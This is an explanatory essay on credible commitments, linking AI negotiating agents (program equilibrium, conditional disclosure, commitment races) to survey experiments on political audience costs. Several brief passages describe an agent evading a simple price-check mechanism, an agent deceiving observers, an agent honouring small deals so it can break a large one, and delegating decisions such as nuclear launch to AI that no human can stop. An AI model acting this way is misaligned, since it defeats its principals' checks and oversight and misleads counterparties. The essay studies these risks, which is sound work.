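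A promise can make a threat more effective. Ransomware victims, for example, are more likely to pay if the hacker can commit to restoring their data. Hammond and colleagues also worry that states could use AI-controlled weapons to make coercive threats that depend on complicated demands. Others can also exploit an agent that has committed to cooperating whatever they do.

Even in ordinary negotiations, one side may gain at the other's expense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Similarly, if two people disagree about which supplier to use, the one whose assistant can commit gets their way. If this keeps happening, the other person may lose trust in the relationship.

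Another danger is that a commitment may be credible only if no human can stop it. The Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system made retaliation more certain but left little chance of correcting a mistake. Hammond and colleagues point out that the need for credibility gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents.

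An audience cost is less dangerous in this respect because it penalises retreat without preventing it. The seller's principal could still step in, sell at 70 and accept the penalty. Reputation also seems to favour promises somewhat over threats. Hammond and colleagues argue that an agent can get a reputation for carrying out threats that harm itself only by suffering that harm, and that it must also avoid being punished for carrying them out.

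Audiences also differ in what they punish. Customers who would punish a seller for failing to deliver might be glad to see an extortionist back down. A marketplace could try to build this into its rules by penalising broken promises and ignoring abandoned threats, but many commitments are both promises and threats. The floor of 80, for example, is a promise to the principal and a threat to the buyer that the agent will walk away.

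### Racing to commit first

In the example with the floor of 80 and the cap of 65, whichever side commits first wins if the other side sees the commitment in time, so both have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose actions for their consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, so that others who learn of the commitment have to adapt to it. These agents also have a reason to wait, learn and think, but Kokotajlo worries that the pressure to be first will make them commit much sooner than they should, sometimes with disastrous results. The post describes its claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though a later note adds that they have stood the test of time.

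Software could make such a race very fast. Suppose the seller's agent commits to 80 and the message takes a second to arrive. If the buyer's agent commits to 65 during that second, the sale is lost even though neither side wanted a stand-off. Speed is only part of the problem, because by "first" Kokotajlo means that the other agent takes the commitment into account when making its own, not that the commitment comes earlier by the clock.

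An agent can therefore gain by refusing to take anything into account. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post that builds on Kokotajlo's, says that "updateless" agents have a strategic advantage in these races if others know they are updateless. Such an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its current situation, so it does not back down when shown a rival commitment, though two such agents could still end up in conflict.

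Commitments that rely on an audience may take longer to make, at least if the audience is human, because an announcement binds an agent only once observers who could punish the agent have noticed the announcement. AI observers might notice it almost immediately.

### Limited and conditional commitments

Less rigid commitments can avoid the clash. One option is to limit the penalty. When each side lost half a unit for every unit by which it missed its target in the earlier example, contradictory announcements led to a total loss of 4, compared with 40 when the penalties were large enough to prevent a sale. Another option is to let agents revise their commitments when circumstances change. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on agents that can renegotiate fairly and transparently. Both options give up some credibility in exchange for safety, and in the model by Sawada and colleagues,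 a penalty can be so small that the negotiator would be better off without it.

A commitment can also depend on what the other side does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, such as taking a step that is hard to reverse, from conditional ones, and argues that the latter can be much more powerful. Unlike an unconditional commitment, a conditional one can solve a prisoner's dilemma. If the seller in the milder example commits unconditionally to making no announcement, the buyer still gains by announcing a cap of 76. But suppose the seller commits to staying quiet if the buyer is committed to doing the same, and to announcing a floor of 84 otherwise. The buyer now gets 20 by committing to stay quiet and 18 by announcing a cap, so it should commit.

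The seller has to choose its condition carefully. If it instead promised to drop its floor whenever the buyer had already announced a cap, it would avoid a deadlock but reward the buyer for committing first.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study a more general approach called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties play a game that leaves none of them worse off than they would have been by default. For example, a buyer and seller heading for deadlock might agree to play out the stand-off as they otherwise would, but to replace a failed sale with some deal that both prefer. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider commitments that others can verify afterwards, which is also when an audience would find out whether an agent had kept its word. In some settings they find efficient ways to decide whether such improvements exist, but in others the problem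 is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Conditional commitments also require each side to know what the other has committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that this can mean revealing an agent's strategy or even its source code, which may be impractical, and that agents' commitments may be incompatible. A seller's agent that lets the buyer inspect its code might also reveal that its principal values the item at only 60.

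## Whether software can bind itself without an audience

So far, the seller's floor of 80 has depended on observers who would penalize the seller for accepting less. If a programmer instead writes the floor into the selling agent's code, a buyer's agent that can read the code and knows nobody will change it in time has no reason to offer 70. Nobody else has to know about the floor or punish anyone, and the buyer does not have to guess the size of a penalty. The final price can even stay secret, which would defeat a commitment that relied on an audience.

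### Programs that read each other

Code can also solve the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, in which buyer and seller would each gain 20 if both stayed quiet, but end up with 18 because each is tempted to make a public demand. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Each side submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. Both sides submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

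If cooperating means staying quiet, two matching programs both stay quiet and each side gains 20. The buyer might submit a different program to try for the 24 it would get by making a demand while the seller stays quiet. But the seller's program would detect the difference and make a demand, so the buyer would get at most 18. Neither side can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The arrangement works even if the two sides will never meet again and nobody else is watching, because each program carries out the punishment itself.

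This program's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It would treat a program that behaved identically but contained one extra space as a defector. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version responds to behaviour instead. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, after 20 steps on average. Every earlier step then cooperates too. Against a buyer's program that always made a demand, the seller's program would stay quiet 5% of the time, so the buyer would gain 0.05 × 24 + 0.95 × 18 = 18.3 on average, still less than 20.

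But program equilibrium doesn't determine what the deal should be. Two programs that trade only at 70 are in equilibrium, and so are two that trade only at 90. If the seller's programmer chooses 90 and the buyer's chooses 70, they lose the sale, just as they would with incompatible public demands. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents will need a way to coordinate when several outcomes are arguably fair.

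### Sharing secrets only with a committed partner

Tennenholtz's solution assumes that each side knows what is at stake for the other. Di Giovanni and Clifton extend the approach to private information, using war as an example. One country offers to divide some territory, and a second country accepts or fights. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war. Letting in inspectors could prevent the war, but they would also discover a weak point in the second country's defences, which the first country could then attack. The second country may therefore keep inspectors out even when its army is strong.

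In Di Giovanni and Clifton's model, each side has a device that sets how it acts and whether it reveals its private information, depending on the other side's device. The second country's device could admit inspectors only if the first country's device commits it to an acceptable division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, the first country learns nothing and faces punishment. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each side expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punish it and it doesn't know their private information. Without conditional disclosure, an outcome must also give no side a reason to lie about its private information, which rules out some efficient deals.

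The previous section ended with the risk that a seller's code might reveal that its principal values the item at only 60. With conditional disclosure, the seller's agent would reveal this value only to a buyer's agent whose code commits it to reveal its own value of 100 and split the difference, at 80. A buyer's agent designed to exploit the information by offering 61 would never receive it.

However, the model assumes that nobody can disclose something false. Inspectors can count tanks, but it is much harder for an agent to prove that its principal values a used phone at 60 rather than 75.

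Di Giovanni and Clifton also give a version that, like Oesterheld's program, checks behaviour instead of looking for an exact copy. It is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. If it does so 1% of the time, a player could gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by deviating.

### Can the other side read the code?

These results hold only if the other side can read the code, trust that it is the code running, and know that the principal cannot override it. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of their time had this much transparency and ability to commit.

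Reading the code is difficult if the agent is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk that draws on sources up to 2020, Leskelä argues that such systems could be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even a complete map of a network's connections may not do much to explain its behaviour. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet Leskelä notes that years of work on their connections had left most of the system unexplained.

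Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside networks, might help. But Leskelä points out that understanding an agent's past decisions does not necessarily let anyone predict what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if it is trying to deceive them. Dividing the agent into simpler modules may not help either, because it could use a trustworthy module as part of an untrustworthy plan.

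Tennenholtz's test partly avoids the problem, since a computer can check whether two files are identical without understanding either. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions even if they run on the same model, and neither could learn the other's instructions just from knowing that they share a model.

A price floor is easier, because it doesn't have to be inside the network. A few lines of ordinary code could block any sale below 80, whatever the network outputs. Leskelä agrees that simple automatic mechanisms can be easy to understand from outside, but warns that an intelligent agent may find a way around them. If the code checks only the price, for example, the seller's agent could agree to 80 and include accessories worth 10. A buyer who expects this will keep asking for accessories. Simple mechanisms also work badly in unexpected situations. Leskelä mentions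 nuclear deterrence, where details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches.

### Is this the code that runs, and can the principal override it?

A seller could show the buyer one program and run another. To deal with this, Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that agents might put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code but not act outside the box, and they would report only what each agent had committed to do and reveal. If a copy tried to take out information that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Both sides would still need a reason to trust the box. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* names trusted hardware and cryptography as fields that may help with commitment problems.

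Leskelä considers other ways to check whether commitments are sincere. Agents could jointly build a much more capable system to judge them, though running it might take more resources than the extra deals would bring in. They could also rely on chains of trust. If agents A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C do because of their shared history, then A and C can verify their agreements through B. These checkers don't have to punish anyone, but they do have to be honest, and concern for their own reputation may keep them honest.

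Even genuine code can mislead, because an agent may have changed something relevant in its surroundings before the code was inspected. For instance, the seller's principal could list the same phone through a second agent that has no price floor.

The principal could also replace the agent. If the principal can restart it tomorrow with a floor of 70, a patient buyer will wait. Schelling's board of directors avoided this problem by not meeting for months. Leskelä notes that appointing an agent with different incentives works as a commitment only if the appointment is credible. But if the principal is kept out, nobody can accept 70 as a last resort, which an audience cost would allow.

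### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes an extreme threat more believable. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate in kind would normally be irrational, so an opponent may doubt that a leader would do it. A computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected people to find automated threats more credible, and they preregistered their hypotheses before running three survey experiments in Britain.

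In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and US intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the second version, that the automated system was on.

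| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
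| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first experiment, automation raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament, but found no significant effect on any of these.

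The second experiment, a harder test, left out the statements about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might let a human override it. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, each MP read both versions in random order.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent", and the results for MPs fit their theory poorly. The MPs who became more cautious did not, on average, think a launch more likely, as they should have if automation worked by making a launch more certain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought they could more easily justify backing down if they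 could point the public to an unprecedented automated threat. Automation would then have worked by reducing the audience cost on the British side.

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports responses to a vaguer public warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after this warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39.1% after the automated one. Most of the increase between the vague warning and the automated threat therefore came from making the threat explicit.

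Schwartz and Horowitz made all the threats in these experiments public to control for audience costs. The results therefore concern what automation adds to a public threat, and don't show whether automation would work without an audience.

Participants also had no reason to doubt that the system was on, though in a real crisis that might be the hardest thing to establish. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, telling the other side privately, or making public statements that would incur audience costs if they proved false. A leader might therefore need an audience to make the automation itself credible.

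### Committing to a signal instead of an action

Sawada and colleagues propose a different use for laws and algorithms, which is to commit a defender, before it learns its own resolve, to a rule about which signal it will send if it is resolved and which if it is not. The defender remains free to fight or concede later. In their model of deterrence, a defender without such a rule who burns money to show resolve has to burn enough to discourage unresolved defenders from doing the same. The rule stops an unresolved defender from copying a resolved one, so the signal only has to be visible and can cost very little.

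In the earlier case, two thirds of challengers would stay away if they were sure of a fight, and the defender is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. A resolved defender has to burn 0.53 without a rule, but only the smallest amount available with one (0.1 in the paper's illustration). The rule raises the defender's average payoff from 0.78 to 1.00 and leaves the probability of war at 0.17.

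If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule reverses the signal by making the unresolved defender burn money while the resolved one does nothing. If the chance of being resolved is 80%, for example, making the resolved defender burn 0.1 would cost 0.08 on average, while making the unresolved one burn it would cost only 0.02. An unresolved defender would never choose to reveal its weakness in this way, so this works only if the rule is binding.

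With even odds, the payoff of 1.00 is higher than the 0.73 a defender gets with an audience-cost ceiling of 0.6, but lower than the 1.15 it gets with a ceiling of 1.02 or more. Sawada and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for any initial odds, provided that the defender can send a signal that reduces its own payoff by a small enough amount, and that its payoff rises increasingly fast as the challenger becomes surer of its resolve.

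The rule works better than a small audience cost because it prevents bluffing. It works worse than a large one because one kind of defender always has to burn some money under the rule, whereas nobody incurs the large audience cost. A large audience cost may also make an unresolved defender willing to fight.

The US DEFCON system already links threat levels to visible, costly military preparations. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would immediately notice any reduction in alert, but he also wanted bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts. Sawada and colleagues suggest that governments could write such rules into law, or let an algorithm assess their resolve and send the corresponding signal. An AI seller could similarly publish a rule under which it pays a small, visible fee whenever its principal has another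 offer of 80.

But a seller with no other offer would also like to pay the fee, and could do so by feeding the agent false information. The buyer would have to trust the rule, the program that applies it and the information the program receives. Sawada and colleagues assume full commitment, and leave to future research the case where a defender can sometimes change its plan or interfere with the algorithm.

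### How language models respond to messages and contracts

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when they learn that the other side has made a commitment. The benchmark has 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built on simple two-player games. In one scenario, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models, each playing against itself, reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time.

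Cobben, Huang and colleagues then tried five additions to the scenarios with six of the models:

- a message in which the other party says that it intends to cooperate
- a contract that commits the other party to cooperating, with significant penalties if it does not
- a contract that penalises either party, including the model itself, for failing to cooperate
- an offer of payment for cooperating
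- a mediator's recommendation to cooperate

All five made the best joint outcome more common on average. The contract that committed only the other party helped least, by 3 percentage points, and the mediator helped most, by 31. (The mediator tells the model what to do, so some of this gain may come from a readiness to follow advice.)

In the game of Chicken, assurances about the other driver raised the crash rate from 6% to 26% with the message and to 38% with the contract, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight. Driving straight is the best response if the other driver will swerve, but both drivers had received the same assurance, and neither had learned that it was under contract too.

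The crashes suggest that a one-sided promise to give way can invite exploitation. They are not evidence against enforceable contracts, because a contract that bound both drivers would have prevented them. The message had this effect even though no penalty backed it, so cheap talk apparently had some influence on the models. Cobben and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and the stronger models of late 2026 may respond differently.

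### Contracts, escrow and what still needs an audience

A real contract can replace the punishment that an audience would impose. The seller's principal could deposit 20 with an escrow service, which holds money until conditions are met, and agree to forfeit it if the phone sells for less than 80. This works like the bet made by Schelling's house-buyer. But if the deposit is in a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out money automatically, there may be nobody the other side could pay to cancel it. The buyer can also see exactly how large the penalty is, which is rarely possible with an audience.

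But the contract can enforce a floor price only if it receives the true sale price. If the buyer pays 80 through the platform and the seller secretly returns 10, the contract will record a price of 80. Neither has a reason to report this, because both prefer a sale at 70 to no sale. A floor price therefore still needs an outside observer, though the observer doesn't have to impose the penalty. A promise to deliver the phone is easier to enforce, because the buyer's payment can stay in escrow until the phone arrives, and a buyer who receives nothing has good reason to complain.

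Contracts and code also suit promises better than threats because they depend on the cooperation of others, which is harder to get for a threat. Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The target of a threat also has little reason to help verify it. A buyer's agent, for example, may prefer not to inspect the seller's code, since a seller gains nothing by coding in a minimum price if it knows that nobody will read it. A public announcement is harder to ignore. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which can suit destructive threats well but may be unable to represent a complicated trade agreement.

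Code and contracts come closest to replacing an audience when a single marketplace runs both agents and handles the payment. The marketplace could block any sale below 80, stop the principal from changing the floor until the listing ends, and confirm both restrictions to the buyer. The buyer then has to trust the marketplace instead of the seller, and the marketplace has a reputation to protect among everyone who trades there.

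An audience matters more when agents belong to firms that don't share a platform, when the principal can step in at any time, or when the commitment concerns something a program cannot check, such as bargaining in good faith. Reputation can support such commitments, but Leskelä warns that it becomes unreliable as the stakes grow. An agent that plans far ahead may honor many small deals so that it can break a large one.

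## Whether audiences punish leaders who break public commitments

Models of audience costs assume that observers will punish leaders who back down from public commitments. Political scientists have tested this mostly by asking citizens to judge hypothetical presidents, because the record of real presidents is misleading.

### Why history hides the punishment

Suppose 100 sellers each announce a floor of 80, and each then gets an offer of 70. Accepting is worth 10 before any penalty from the seller's audience. Half of the sellers would face a penalty of 15 for accepting, so they refuse. The other half would face a penalty of 4, so they accept. The average penalty across all 100 sellers is 9.50, but someone who studied only those who backed down would find an average of 4, because the larger penalty deterred every seller who faced it.

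This selection effect also distorts the record of international crises. Tomz explains that leaders will tend to avoid backing down when citizens would react most harshly, so audience costs could be powerful yet largely invisible. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco report that after 20 years of research, the conventional wisdom was that nobody could measure audience costs, and some researchers called them the "dark matter" of political science.

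Selection effects make even a clear finding hard to interpret. Trager and Lynn Vavreck cite a 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans, which found that democratic leaders could expect to stay in office no longer after winning a war than after losing one. Voters may care little about foreign crises, or leaders may fight only wars they could lose without being removed from office.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dealt with the problem by inferring audience costs from the pattern of threats and retreats. A survey experiment avoids it more directly, because researchers randomly choose which participants read about a leader who backs down.

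### The first experiment

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence. In a survey of 1,127 US adults, participants read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Depending on the version, the US president either stayed out of the conflict or threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Other details varied at random, including the attacker's strength, its motives and whether its success would affect American safety and prosperity.

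Of those who read that the president stayed out, 33% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat. The difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval from 10 to 22) is an audience cost by Fearon's test, because the two presidents end up with the same policy and result, and only one made a threat.

Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions and throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. The costs also increased with the level of escalation, but Trager and Vavreck point out that Tomz found a larger cost only for presidents who backed down after fighting had begun. Adding a display of force to a verbal threat made no detectable difference. These results seem to give only limited support to Fearon's 1994 model, in which the cost of retreat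 grows as a crisis goes on, while both sides are still holding out.

### Choosing the size of the cost

Trager and Vavreck therefore looked for another way for a president to raise the audience cost before any fighting, and found that the wording of the threat could do this. Their first experiment, in 2006, had 10,400 participants. In the scenario, a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour and eventually invaded, and the United States did not intervene.

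When the president had said that the United States would stay out, 40% approved. Approval was 25% when the president had said that the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% when the president had said that the US military would protect the smaller country. The specific commitment lowered approval by 24 points and the vague one by about 15. Support or criticism from the opposition party had no measurable effect on this difference.

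A vague threat is easier to back down from, but an opponent has less reason to believe it. By the same logic, a seller who says "I won't go below 80" should have more to lose by accepting 70 than one who says "I'm hoping for about 80".

### Retreat compared with a lost war

Tomz's experiment measured how much retreat hurts a leader, but not how much war would, and a threat is credible only if war would hurt the leader less than retreat. In October 2008, Trager and Vavreck ran a second experiment, with 2,500 participants, that measured both. The two versions that ended in war described a 12-month campaign in which more than 4,000 US troops died.

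| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 35% |
| Threatened force, then backed down | 24% |
| Threatened force, fought and lost | 40% |
| Threatened force, fought and won | 55% |

Once the president has made the threat, even one who goes to war and loses gets 16 points more approval than one who backs down. Trager and Vavreck note that people may prefer peace on the eve of a conflict and still think less of a president who gets it by backing down.

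The audience cost, the difference between 35% and 24%, accounts for 11 of the 16 points. The other 5 are the gap between losing a war and staying out, which is too small to be statistically significant. The threat is credible in this experiment partly because participants were forgiving of a failed war. If only 20% had approved of the president who lost, backing down would still have been the more popular choice, even with an audience cost of 11 points.

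After a lost war, 53% of respondents disapproved of a Republican president, but only 34% disapproved of a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck attribute this to Democrats' reputation for being reluctant to use force, which leads voters to assume that a Democrat who goes to war had good reason to. A follow-up with 664 students gave similar results when it described a Democratic president as having a reputation as either a hawk or a dove. The basic audience cost, which is the added disapproval for making a threat and then backing down, did not depend on party.

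### What does the audience object to?

People who disapprove of an empty threat might object to the leader breaking their word, or they might object to the threat itself. Only the first objection gives a leader a reason to follow through. Suppose an audience imposes a penalty of 12 on any seller who announces a floor, whether or not the seller sticks to it. Accepting 70 is then worth 10 − 12 = −2 and refusing is worth −12, so the seller still accepts. The penalty may discourage sellers from announcing floors, but it gives them no reason to keep to one.

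If people care about consistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Woodrow Wilson, for example, campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and took the country into it in 1917. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) with 2,226 people recruited online in the summer of 2014. The scenario was close to Tomz's, but the president could break either a commitment to intervene or a commitment to stay out. The table shows the percentage who approved.

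| | President did not use force | President used force |
|---|---|---|
| **Had said the US would stay out** | 51% | 41% |
| **Had threatened to use force** | 29% | 53% |

Among presidents who did not use force, the one who had threatened to do so lost 22 points. Among those who used force, the one who had promised not to do so lost 12 points. Participants punished both kinds of inconsistency, which is strong evidence that breaking a commitment matters in itself.

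Respondents punished the broken threat significantly more than the broken promise to stay out. One way to explain this is to average across the table. Presidents who kept their word averaged 52% approval and those who broke it averaged 35%, a difference of 17 points. Presidents who had made a threat averaged 5 points less than those who had promised to stay out. On this account, the president who backed down from a threat lost 5 points for having made it, on top of the 17 that either president lost for inconsistency.

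Levy and colleagues suggest other explanations. People may take "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now", so joining the war later hardly breaks the promise. They may also assume that a president who goes to war after promising not to has learned something new. Participants were 8 points more likely to assume this about the president who joined the war than about the one who backed down.

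All these presidents either made a threat or promised to stay out. Levy and colleagues note that earlier experiments also generally compare the empty threat with a public statement that the country will stay out. Some of the approval for the president who stays out could therefore be a reward for keeping that promise. A president who had said nothing might get less approval, in which case the true audience cost would be smaller than these experiments suggest.

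### Belligerence and inconsistency

Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that audiences can punish leaders both for being inconsistent and for threatening force at all. To separate the two, they compare approval of a president who stays out of a conflict, one who threatens force and backs down, and one who threatens force and follows through. The belligerence cost is the difference in approval between the president who stays out and the one who follows through. The inconsistency cost is the difference between the one who follows through and the one who backs down, and the two costs add up to the total audience cost.

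In the original US sample, the audience cost was 1.36 points on a seven-point approval scale. Inconsistency accounted for 0.80 points and belligerence for 0.56. About two fifths of the apparent punishment for backing down was therefore punishment for getting involved at all.

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 3,000 people in each, and reported it in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*. They left out the leader's party and used the local title, such as "Chancellor" in Germany. The supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, gives the change in approval for each comparison, with negative numbers for punishment and positive numbers for reward.

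| | Whole audience cost (backing down compared with staying out) | Belligerence (carrying out a threat compared with staying out) | Inconsistency (backing down compared with carrying out the threat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
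| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| Original US study | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

Leaders who made empty threats lost approval in every country, so the effect is not limited to Americans. But the effect was only about half as large as in the original study, even in the United States. The average loss was 0.66, about a third of a standard deviation, and the loss in India was less than half that.

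The belligerence results are much less consistent. Participants in Germany and Israel punished leaders for going to war, those in Nigeria strongly rewarded it, and the average effect across all seven countries was not statistically different from zero. In the United States, participants in the original study punished going to war, but those in the replication rewarded it. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect, but cannot show, that US involvement in the war in Ukraine had made intervention more popular.

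Much of the variation comes from differences between individuals. Doves punished leaders for threatening and using force, while hawks rewarded them for it. Hawks also punished inconsistency more than doves did. But there was no strong evidence that the total audience cost differed between the two groups.

These patterns suggest that Kertzer and Brutger's measure of inconsistency also reflects whether people like the use of force, because it compares a leader who used force with one who did not. Nigerians were the most enthusiastic about a leader who fought, and by this measure they also appear to punish inconsistency most. Israelis were the least enthusiastic and appear to punish it least. Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing presidents who did the same thing after saying different things. The comparison in the first column of the table also avoids it, since neither leader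 uses force, but it cannot separate punishment for breaking a commitment from punishment for making the threat.

### When people already have a view

In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) asked whether consistency still matters to people who care about the policy itself. In a survey experiment on trade, participants learned that their leader had broken an international agreement. The news affected only those with no opinion on trade, while those who supported or opposed free trade reacted little.

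This seems to conflict with the results for military threats, but the scenarios may explain the difference. Tomz and most of those who followed him described one unnamed country invading another. Few participants could have had a settled opinion about whether to defend an unnamed country, so they had little to judge apart from the president's conduct. Real crises involve countries and causes that people already have feelings about. If Chaudoin's result also applies to real crises, the experiments probably overstate the penalty a real president would face.

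It would also mean that a leader who breaks an agreement loses support mainly among people without strong views. The size of the loss would depend on how many of them there are and whether they hear about the breach.

### Reputation or competence?

One reason citizens might dislike inconsistency is that they want other countries to believe what their own country says. Tomz found preliminary evidence that audience costs arise from concern for the country's or leader's international reputation. When Levy and colleagues asked follow-up questions, they found that the belief that other countries would now doubt US threats and promises was a major factor in the punishment of both kinds of inconsistency. Opinions of the president's competence played a smaller and less regular part.

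In Smith's model, voters punish a leader who breaks a promise because they infer that the leader is incompetent. This explanation also has some support. According to Levy and colleagues, Levendusky and Horowitz found in a 2012 experiment that judgments of competence were important in the decision to punish. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions the evidence that voters punish empty threats because such threats tarnish the nation's honour, and considers incompetence and belligerence as well as inconsistency.

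Why audiences punish broken commitments affects which retreats they will forgive. Voters who worry about a president's competence have no cause to punish a change of course made for a good reason, and may even see it as wise. A good reason might help less with voters who worry about the country's reputation for keeping its word, since other countries would still have seen the United States fail to do what it said.

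### Excuses

Levy and colleagues also tested how much a good reason helps a president who changes course. Two more groups read that the president had done so after receiving new information about whether getting involved was in the country's interests, and that military experts agreed with the change.

| | Approval without new information | Approval with new information | Approval of a president who did the same but had said so from the start |
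|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then backed down | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% | 53% |

When the president cited new information, backing down was more popular than having stayed out from the start, and the audience cost of 22 points became a gain of 14. A president who broke a promise to stay out also did better when citing new information, and ended up about level with one who had threatened force and used it. Levendusky and Horowitz had found something similar, with 39% approving of a president who backed down after citing new information and 33% approving of one who never got involved, although that difference was not statistically significant.

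An excuse that always worked this well would leave the threat with little force, like the scratch that let the seller go below 80.

But the participants didn't have to decide whether the excuse was genuine, because the scenario presented the new information and the experts' agreement as facts. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two separately and found that each reduced the punishment, with new intelligence reducing it slightly more. Trager and Vavreck found that a weaker excuse did not reduce the audience cost. Their president said only that using force was not in the country's interests at this time and promised to use diplomatic pressure instead.

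The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that people forgive a leader for backing down when something has changed or when someone else supports the decision, but not when the leader merely announces a change of mind. Such an audience could still make threats credible, because a bluffer who had learned nothing new would face the full penalty for retreating, unless they could invent intelligence or find compliant experts. A leader who discovered that the war would be a disaster could retreat with a smaller penalty.

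### From approval ratings to a leader's incentives

These experiments measure what people say about a fictional leader right after reading a short story. For audience costs to constrain a real leader, the leader would have to expect a similar reaction and care enough about it to act differently.

There is good reason to think that leaders care about public approval. Trager and Vavreck use approval as a stand-in for what presidents want because it is closely related to their chances of re-election. They also quote Henry Kissinger, who in 1971 advised Richard Nixon to delay the US withdrawal from Vietnam so that any bad results would come "too late to affect the election". But as Kissinger's advice shows, a leader can avoid punishment by timing a decision. A 16-point loss that would be serious a month before an election might be forgotten if it came three years earlier.

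The experiments also ensure that the audience pays attention. Participants read about the threat and the retreat within a few sentences of each other, and Trager and Vavreck kept the facts on the screen while people answered. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues included only people who had passed attention checks. Outside an experiment, voters would hear about the threat and the retreat from politicians and journalists with their own interpretations, and many would miss one or both. Trager and Vavreck expect this to make the size of an audience cost harder for a president to control than it was in their study.

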